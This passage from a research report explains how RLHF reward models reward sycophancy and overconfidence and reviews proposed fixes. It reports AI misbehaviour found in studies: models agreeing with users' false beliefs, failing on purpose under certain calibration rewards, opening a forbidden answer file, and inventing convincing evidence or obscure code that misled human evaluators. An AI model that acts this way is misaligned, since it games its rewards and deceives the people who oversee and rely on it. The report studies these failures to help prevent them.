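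Projection did not solve this. On one set of questions, it made Skywork-Qwen-8B accept fewer wrong suggestions (16%, down from 36.5%). But on questions that the model would have got wrong by itself, it also made the model accept fewer right suggestions (16.8%, down from 57%). On mathematics questions, AllenAI's model became more likely to accept wrong suggestions (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and far less likely to accept right ones (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

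Fein and colleagues explain that agreement overlaps with useful signals in the activations. Users are often right, so an answer that agrees with them is often right as well, and a reward model may represent the two in a similar way. Return to the example with two activations, and suppose that agreement now points in the direction p = (0.6, 0.8), partly along the correctness axis. The reward model gives the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5. A right answer at (1, 0) scores 1, and a wrong one at (0, 0) scores 0. Projecting out agreement moves the right answer to

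(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

which scores only 0.64 − 0.24 = 0.40. The correction has removed more than half of the reward for being right, even though this answer involved no agreement with anybody.

Subtracting the same direction from every answer also can't separate deserved agreement from undeserved, because that requires judging the user's claim. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a similar failure in the older reward model, where telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake raised the score. Removing three components linked to such phrases reversed only part of the increase. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement instead.

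### Rewarding confidence only when an answer deserves it

Besides hedging, a model can express uncertainty by stating its confidence as a number, which is easier to check against its accuracy. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to these numbers. They took the same answer and attached either a random high confidence score, from 7 to 10, or a random low one, from 0 to 3. The reward models tended to prefer the version with the high score, whether the answer had originally won or lost its comparison.

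This could explain why language models become overconfident during RLHF. In the models Leng and colleagues examined, stated confidence was spread across the scale before RLHF and bunched near the top afterwards.

They proposed two corrections to PPO, a widely used algorithm for the reinforcement learning step. PPO-M changes the reward model. It makes four versions of each preference pair, by giving the better and the worse answer a high and a low confidence score, and then fine-tunes the reward model to minimize

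−log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high))

where σ is the same curve that turns score gaps into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term rewards high confidence in the better answer, and the second rewards low confidence in the worse one. But "better" here means the answer that won in the preference data. If raters had chosen a smooth wrong answer, PPO-M would teach the reward model to approve of confidence in it.

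PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, obtains a score r̂ for what remains, and compares this with a running average r̄ of recent scores:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%.

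The formula has two weaknesses. Because r is linear in s, the reward is always highest at one end of the scale, so a model gains nothing by honestly stating 70%. The running average also mixes different prompts, although preference labels only determine how an answer scores relative to other answers to the same prompt. A difficult question might have low scores for all its answers, including the right one.

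Both methods nevertheless reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. For one model answering common-sense questions directly, the error was 17.3 percentage points after ordinary PPO, 12.1 after PPO-M and 4.6 after PPO-C, with accuracy at 76–77% in all three. But the model's confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one was about 58% after ordinary PPO, 56% after PPO-M and 58% after PPO-C. On this test, the methods mainly lowered the model's confidence overall, which is an improvement but doesn't help a user identify which answers to doubt.

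### Rewards that favour honest confidence

Later work uses rewards that are highest when the model states its real chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined a reward for correctness with the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared error of a forecast. If a model states confidence c, its reward is

right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

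If the model has probability p of being right and states confidence c, its expected reward is p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c². The slope of this with respect to c is 2(p − c), so the reward is highest when the model states its true probability of being right, c = p. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the reward also favors answering as accurately as possible. Damani and colleagues report that this reward substantially improved calibration while maintaining accuracy, whereas ordinary training on correctness made calibration worse.

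The two parts must be weighted carefully because a model can make a perfect forecast by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. With the Brier score alone, this earns the maximum reward of zero. If the reward is correctness minus twice the Brier penalty, an honest attempt has an expected value of p(2p − 1), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by failing on purpose at any question it would probably get wrong.

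Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained a small language model on questions that came with source passages, some of which they had removed to make the questions harder. Its accuracy depended heavily on the reward:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
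|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some models trained with such rewards replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

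Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that still encourage correct answers but differ in how they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. Some penalize overconfidence more, which would suit a medical assistant better than a quiz game. In most of their experiments, the trained models tended toward overconfidence or underconfidence as intended.

These rewards require someone to know which answers are right, so they work best on tasks that rely least on human raters' judgment and are harder to use for advice or open-ended conversation. They also score only the confidence a model states as a number, so a model could learn to report 60% honestly while still writing in a tone that suggests certainty.

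### When a correction overshoots

The same projection can improve calibration in one reward model and worsen it in another. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's correctness and the level of confidence (low, medium or high) that the reward model preferred for it. Projection at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which was already the best calibrated at 0.35, full strength lowered it to 0.13 and half strength left it unchanged. At α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for all five models. Too high a value is harmful because the projection multiplies the component along p by 1 − α. When α is 1.5, this factor is −0.5, which reverses the bias at half its original size.

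A correction can also fail because it uses the wrong comparison. Across a large collection of answers, long ones might score higher simply because some prompts call for long answers and also attract good ones. But training compares answers to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a published method that removes the overall relationship between length and reward. Across five reward models, it reduced the average correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias.

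Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that after other researchers retrained a reward model to reduce several biases, its preference for lists, which the retraining had not addressed, rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Lamparth and colleagues traced such a side effect from the reward model to the policy. They trained a small language model with Skywork-Llama-8B, a reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each word fragment in the answer. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 fragments to 170. Stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the tendency to give in to users did not change significantly.

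They interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. A policy that has to write shorter answers can start by cutting its caveats. But confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new overconfidence probably came from the loss of accuracy. The shorter answers may have left out reasoning that helped the model reach the right answer.

In the runs without a length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they were before training, even though those runs used the same reward model, which gives hedged answers lower scores. A bias that is clear in a test of the reward model therefore doesn't always appear in the policy.

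Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. They construct four cases that share a reward model, a correction and a set of test answers, and differ only in the language model that training starts from. The correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, shifts the bias to a different feature in the third, and lowers true quality in the fourth. A tester cannot distinguish these cases using any score calculated from the test answers, even if they know the true quality of every answer, because the trained policies write different answers from the ones in the test. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

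They recommend trying the corrected reward model on at least two different starting models. A developer can do this without a full training run by generating many answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. If the selected answers are shorter than before but also more confident, more flattering or more often wrong, the correction has failed in a way the original test could not detect.

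## Estimating and limiting how far training amplifies a bias

Tests of a reward model show which answers it favours and by how much, but not how often the trained policy will give such answers. A bias of a few percentage points in the labels can lead the policy to give the favoured answers regularly, because its probabilities depend exponentially on the reward model's scores. Developers can roughly estimate this effect before training and adjust the reward to limit it.

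### From three percentage points to a habit

Suppose a worried user states a mistaken belief. Raters compare an answer that soothes the user by agreeing with one that gently corrects the mistake, and rested raters choose each half the time. In the example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mentioned earlier, strain raises the soothing answer's chance of winning by 0.15 in 20% of labels, so its overall chance becomes

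0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

and the Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a score gap of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the mistaken user in 30% of its answers, and only agreement affects the score. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.12β), where β is the optimization pressure. At β = 10 this factor is about 3.3, which raises the agreement rate from 30% to about 59%.

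| β | Factor | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 33% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 59% |
| 20 | 11 | 83% |
| 100 | 165,000 | over 99.99% |

All the inputs are illustrative, but the values of β are realistic. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set the KL penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, which means a β between 10 and 100. They calculate that at β = 10, a preference shared by 80% of raters would appear in 99.9999% of the ideal policy's answers.

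Real training runs usually stop well short of the ideal policy. Suppose the scores of answers to the same prompt also vary for unrelated reasons, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. At β = 10, the ideal policy's answers would score about ten standard deviations above the starting average, and the starting model would practically never write such an answer. A run that reached two standard deviations would correspond to β = 2, where the model agrees about 35% of the time. The table therefore shows the policy that training moves toward, which a particular run may not reach. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that stopping early can't fully remove the bias, because the target itself is biased.

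### The covariance theorem

The example allowed only two scores. Shapira and colleagues prove a result for any pattern of scores. Give each answer the weight e^(βr), the factor by which training multiplies its probability before rescaling. A behaviour becomes more common if the starting model's answers that show it tend to have larger weights than the rest. Covariance measures that tendency, and the exact change is

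rate after − rate before = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

Here A is 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for any other answer. Both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers to one prompt. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the right-hand side becomes

p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀)

where p is the starting rate, w₁ is the average weight of answers with the behaviour, and w₀ is the average weight of the others. In the example at β = 10, p is 0.3, w₁ is about 3.3 and w₀ is 1. The formula gives 0.29, the rise from 30% to 59%.

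The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected. This is true at moderate pressure, since a starting rate of 0.1% would rise only to about 0.3% at β = 10. But at β = 100, the ideal policy would agree more than 99% of the time.

Under weak optimization there is a simpler test. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

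β · p(1 − p) · (average score with the behaviour − average score without it)

The behaviour therefore becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average. This is the mean-gap condition. At β = 1 it predicts a rise of 2.5 percentage points, close to the exact 2.6. At β = 40 it would predict that the model agrees 131% of the time, an impossible figure, so it isn't suitable for estimating the size of a large change.

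Strong optimization can even reverse the direction of the change. In a case modelled on one of the paper's counterexamples, every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth is brilliant and scores 2. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, and at β = 1 the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 42%. At β = 3 it instead falls to 17%, because the brilliant corrections receive much more weight. The opposite case is more worrying, since a few unusually charming wrong answers could come to dominate even if corrections score higher on average. Developers should therefore compare average weights at the β they plan to use, with enough samples to include rare high scores.

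### How raters' choices produce the gap

Optimization amplifies a gap in the scores but doesn't create it. When the reward comes from human preferences, Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to what they call mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. They define the raters' bias as

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices exactly, B equals the difference in average scores. In the worked example P is 0.53 for every mixed pair, so B is 0.12.

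The share of votes that agreeing answers win does not determine the sign of B. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the votes, but B is −0.09 because the fawning answers' very low scores pull down the average. By the mean-gap condition, training should reduce agreement. But at β = 10 the ideal policy would agree about 96% of the time, because it would drop the fawning answers and keep the ones raters mildly liked.

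Real preferences never fit the formula exactly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive B still guarantees a positive gap if the reward model's predictions are accurate enough. When all the probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, a B as small as 0.12 guarantees a positive gap only if the average error on mixed pairs is below about 2 percentage points, which is a demanding standard. With a larger error, the gap could still be positive, but the developer would have to measure it directly.

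The theory doesn't depend on why raters prefer agreement. They may find it kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sharing the user's mistake makes the bias strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. They did not test this, but a company could by having each prompt's writer and a stranger label the same pairs of answers.

### Why more labels do not remove a shared shift

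Independent errors that favour neither answer average out as the data grow. If rested raters split evenly, the standard error of their vote share is 5 percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. The three-point shift in the example doesn't average out, and with more labels the reward model only learns it more precisely.

Shared working conditions can also correlate raters' errors. Survey statisticians measure the cost with the Kish design effect, named after Leslie Kish:

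D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between two raters in the same group. Dividing the total number of raters by D gives the number of independent raters who would provide the same precision. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with ρ = 0.1, D is 20.9, which is why they are worth only about 48. (This assumes one label per rater.)

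The standard error of the vote share is then about 7 points instead of 1.6, so an auditor would be very unlikely to detect a three-point shift. Hiring more people at the same five sites wouldn't help much, because with this correlation five groups can never give more precision than 50 independent raters. Spreading the original 1,000 raters over 50 groups of 20 would give the precision of about 345 independent raters.

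Correlation alone doesn't change the expected size of the shift. But with so few effective raters, a single dataset can lean several points either way by chance, and training will amplify that lean just as it would a lasting one.

### Choosing the best of N answers

Keeping the highest-scoring of N answers, the shortcut suggested earlier for trying out a corrected reward model, is called best-of-N selection. It also shows some of this amplification without any training. An answer wins if it beats the N − 1 others, so its chance depends on its rank among the answers the starting model might have written. Shapira and colleagues prove that

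rate after − rate before = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than this one. As N grows, the power N − 1 gives more and more weight to the very highest-ranked answers.

Because only rank matters, the size of the gap has an effect only when scores also vary for other reasons. If only agreement affected the score, an agreeing answer would win whenever the model wrote at least one, which happens 94% of the time for N = 8. With the bell-shaped variation described earlier, which has a standard deviation of one point, choosing the best of 16 raises agreement from 30% to only about 34%. A realistic estimate therefore needs both the gap and the spread of scores for each prompt.

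### What happens with real models

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three open reward models trained on human preferences, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions from collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user responded to the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the facts, then scored all 128.

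Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher for the challenges than for the suggestions. Corrections had the higher average reward on the remaining 60–70% of prompts, so training on this reward should make the policy less sycophantic there.

The researchers then tested this prediction with best-of-N selection, using answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This usefully checks whether the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's, though some success was likely because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers.

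They also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that rater bias was the cause. The instructions for writing agreeing answers may also have made those answers more encouraging or less hedged. The researchers didn't control for length or tone, and reward models can strongly favor certain lengths and tones.

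The same reward model can also give different results under different kinds of optimization. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, asked for feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Best-of-N selection with a reward model called UltraRM made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely, while selection with Starling-RM, which had learned only from synthetic preferences, made it follow the user's opinion less closely. Yet a language model that its developers had trained against Starling-RM was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from.

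Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested successive versions of several models on three sycophancy benchmarks. Much of the sycophancy was already present after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers), and preference training often added little or nothing. This fits the finding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that raters' preference for agreement varies in size and direction. The covariance theorem is consistent with all these outcomes, since it predicts a rise in sycophancy only where the scores favour agreement.

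Sycophancy can also rise during preference training without any biased raters. The open model OLMo 3 was trained on pairs in which a strong model had usually written the preferred answer and a much weaker, far less sycophantic model the rejected one. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge check these pairs. It found sycophancy in less than 1% of them, more often in the rejected answers. The trained model still became much more likely to abandon an answer when a user objected, apparently because it had learned the general difference between the strong and weak models. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), developers could remove over 70% of the data without reducing the effect. An increase in sycophancy after training is therefore weak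 evidence of rater bias.

### Lowering the pressure

The simplest way to limit how much training amplifies a bias is to use a smaller β, but this also limits how much it amplifies good preferences. Suppose 70% of raters choose the right answer to a question and the starting model gives it half the time. The ideal policy is right 70% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% of the time at β = 10.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with one that makes the policy reproduce the reward model's own probabilities. In the two-answer example, a 53–47 preference would stay at 53–47. In experiments with two small language models, this reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. Slocum and colleagues instead split the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the policy close to the starting model and one that keeps its answers varied. They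 got the best results with settings between ordinary training and a full match to raters' preferences, and suggest that some amplification helps by averaging out raters' mistakes. Matching works better for questions of taste than for questions of fact, where it would preserve the minority's errors.

### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting only the behaviour that worries the developer. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary trained one, as measured by KL divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They prove that exactly one such policy exists, and that training produces it if the developer replaces the reward with

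r(x, y) − c · A(x, y)

on prompts that contain a false belief. A is 1 if the answer endorses that belief and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the size of the penalty. (The paper calls it λ, the letter used here for the strength of the KL penalty.)

To find c, start with the odds of agreement. Ordinary training multiplies them by w₁/w₀, the ratio of the two average weights. The penalty lowers the score of every agreeing answer by c, which multiplies its weight by e^(−βc). Agreement stays at its starting rate when the two effects cancel:

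e^(−βc) · w₁/w₀ = 1, so c = ln(w₁/w₀) / β

If w₁ is smaller than w₀, training already reduces agreement and the right penalty is zero. In the worked example, the penalty c is 0.12, and subtracting it returns agreement to 30% at any β. When scores vary within each group, c depends on β. In the case with the fawning answers, c is 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.40 at β = 10, so a developer who changes β has to recalculate the penalty.

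Calculating c for each prompt would take a lot of work, and the values might not apply to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for a set of prompts, which holds agreement steady on average but lets it rise on some prompts and fall on others. Either version only prevents an increase, so if the starting model agrees with 30% of mistakes, the corrected one will too. This limitation matters a great deal if most sycophancy comes from earlier training.

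The paper doesn't test the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried something similar. They trained a probe on a reward model's activations to give each answer a sycophancy score, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. When they used this corrected reward to select the best of up to 32 answers, the feedback on poems followed users' opinions less closely as the number of answers grew. They didn't train a policy on the corrected reward or measure how the correction affected general quality.

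### Building a reliable detector

The detector must identify agreement with false beliefs, because a detector of agreement in general would punish a model for agreeing with a user that the earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman found that examples about matters of opinion taught their probe to detect agreement in general. They added factual examples in which an answer counted as sycophantic only if both the user and the model were wrong. The developer therefore needs to know whether each claim is true, which is easy for trivia but often impossible for advice about a marriage.

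Their probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. But if only 5% of a model's answers endorse a false belief and the probe is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, then in 1,000 answers it would correctly flag 47 and wrongly flag 57.

Missed cases are a bigger problem, because training makes them more common. Suppose half the agreeing answers in the worked example endorse the mistake openly, half do so by implication, and the detector catches only the open ones. With the same penalty of 0.12 at β = 10, agreement rises to 48% instead of staying at 30%, and about three-quarters of it is implied. The detector would register only a fall in open agreement.

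A penalty on individual answers also works only if some of the answers are sycophantic. Fel and colleagues had little success with such penalties on the OLMo 3 data, where hardly any answer looked sycophantic. They used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs without a separate reward model. Filtering out suspect pairs and penalizing suspect answers did about as well as training less. They succeeded when they penalized how much the model's preference between two answers depended on an internal direction associated with sycophancy. This kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved the gains on general benchmarks, in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

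In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers as it trains, so a detector has more answers to examine. Fel and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic puzzles with a forbidden file that contained the target number. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a detector's score from the reward nearly eliminated this behavior, and the model learned to solve 96–98% of the puzzles honestly.

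How training uses the detector's score affects whether the detector keeps working. When training could adjust the model's activations directly to lower the score, the original detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing. When the score could influence only which answers the model learned to write, accuracy stayed at 87–90%. Refitting the detector to the trained model restored accuracy to 97–98% in every case. A developer who uses an agreement penalty should therefore let the score influence only which answers the model learns to write, refit the detector regularly on fresh examples, and have people read a sample of the answers it passes.

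## Testing whether the trained model misleads its evaluators

Reading a sample of a trained model's answers helps only if the readers can tell which ones are wrong. Training on approval may make mistakes harder to spot, and readers would then believe the model had improved when it hadn't. A developer can check for this by measuring how well people judge the model's answers before and after training.

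### What to compare

The test needs questions with known answers and evaluators who don't know which version of the model they are judging. The experimenter compares the versions on three measures: how often the model is right, how often evaluators approve of its answers, and the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct.

Approval depends on the other two figures and on how many right answers the evaluators accept:

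approval = (share right × acceptance of right answers) + (share wrong × false positive rate)

Suppose a model is right half the time, and evaluators accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Approval is then 55%. If training raises accuracy to 80% and the acceptance rates stay the same, approval rises to 64%. It also rises to 64% if accuracy stays at 50% but evaluators start accepting 58% of the wrong answers. A developer who looked only at approval couldn't tell these cases apart.

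The false positive rate can also be misleading if the two versions get different questions wrong. Suppose half of the original model's mistakes are obvious ones that evaluators accept 20% of the time, and half are subtle ones that they accept 60% of the time. The overall rate is 40%. If training removes all the obvious mistakes, the rate rises to 60%, although no answer has become more convincing. Calculating the rate only on questions that both versions got wrong is therefore safer.

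### The experiment on stories and programs

Wen and colleagues presented the best-known test of this kind at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. In one task, a model answered questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). For each question, it had to choose between a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. In the other task, a model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

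The researchers used two open models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate example answers and then trained them with PPO. For the questions about passages, they tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, the stand-in for human approval described earlier.

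Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about passages. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for the passages and 20 for the programs, but after a practice round they dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. They also paid more for correct judgements, so these evaluators were probably more careful than most.

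Each evaluator stated how confident they were that an answer was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted confidence above 50% as approval. The table gives the results for 250 questions per task.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
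| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reproduces the figure. With the task-specific one, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. (A response of "not sure" counted as a rejection, which may have added some errors on right answers.)

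The false positive rate rose by 18 to 24 points, which is too large an increase to be luck. Each rate comes from about 100 questions that both versions got wrong, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 points. Most evaluators also did worse individually (71% and 76% of them on the passages, and 90% on the programs). But the programming result depends on only ten people, and their increase in errors was barely significant (p = 0.049).

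Laziness among the evaluators doesn't explain the result. They used the full three minutes on the passages for both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the other version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The model was given no information about the people who would judge its answers, so the experiment could reveal whether it exploited weaknesses common among evaluators, but not whether it targeted particular evaluators. The researchers also didn't vary the time limit or record whether evaluators were tired, so the results don't show how much time pressure or fatigue mattered.

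### What misled the evaluators

On the passages, both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. In an answer about open-access journals, the trained model made up quotations with figures for the benefit to national economies. An evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The original model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model argued for the same option throughout, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

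Evaluators wrote three to five tests for a program. Incorrect programs from the trained model often passed all of them, while those from the original model typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. The evaluator rejected the better program because its clear layout made the mistake easy to see, and approved the worse one because it passed every test they tried.

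Many evaluators first looked for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these, which would be an improvement if the rest of the program were right. But here the underlying error remained, and evaluators had lost a warning sign.

Wen and colleagues found that a probe couldn't replace the human evaluators. The probing method had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the models from this experiment, it did little better than guessing.

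### Training on correctness instead

To find out whether the reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models with rewards based on true correctness. The passage model earned a reward only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions.

Accuracy rose, as expected. Approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the approval-based rewards. On the passages, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often answered that they were unsure. On the programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. So reinforcement learning alone didn't make wrong answers as persuasive as the approval-based rewards did.

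This comparison is essential because training on correctness can also make answers harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to solve school mathematics problems correctly, without rewarding it for convincing anyone. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. They eventually became largely unintelligible, though they still reached the right answer. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. An experimenter who saw only that decline might have wrongly attributed it to a reward for persuasion.

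### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment but ended up questioning it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), which ICLR later accepted for its 2026 blog-post track. They ran the original code for the passage task with the general reward model and got a similar pattern, with the reward rising while accuracy drifted down. But the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

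The likely cause was that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but not this much. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to determine the right answer, it judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These are an AI's estimates, though GPT-4o chose the right answer at least 92% of the time when it had the full passage.

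During training, both reward models scored the policy's argument without seeing any of the passage, so they couldn't check a quotation or tell which option was right. They could still give higher scores to arguments that sounded plausible. The policy could seldom work out the right answer and had little to gain from it when it did, so inventing plausible evidence for a guess was about the only way left to earn more reward.

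A table in the original paper's appendix doesn't list the passage among the inputs to either the reward models or the policy. The policy did receive the beginning of the passage, so a reader could easily take the omission as shorthand.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code truncated roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read. This could partly explain the loss of readability, but they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

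### What happened when the model could read

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the passage task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, so they had to switch to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at around 50%. Some of the rise may have come from the model learning to finish its answers in the required format, since it sometimes ran out of space early in training. But guessing between two options gives only 50%, so the model must have learned to use the passage.

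In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but took the passages away again, so the policy got the short extract and the reward model got none of the passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing what the developers wanted, and they count this run as free of it because accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose.

That definition seems too narrow. If the reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, the policy has still learned something other than how to answer correctly, and it may well have learned to sound convincing. Accuracy barely fell in the original experiment either. Only human evaluators could have shown whether the new model's wrong answers had become more convincing, but Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study.

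This run also conflicts with their statement that the missing information fully explains the reward hacking in the original simulation. The hacking, as they define it, disappeared even though the information was still missing, so the change of model or instructions must have mattered. They didn't test those two changes separately.

They didn't retrain a model with the task-specific reward model or repeat the programming experiment. Each long run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team had a tight academic budget. Their result therefore covers only one of the original three settings and provides no direct evidence about human judgements. In that setting, a policy and reward model with access to the facts produced a large gain in accuracy.

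### Is limited information realistic?

The original team defended the design in a reply published with an earlier version of the critique. They wrote that they had meant to imitate flawed supervision, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document. They said they hadn't prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading ones may do the same.

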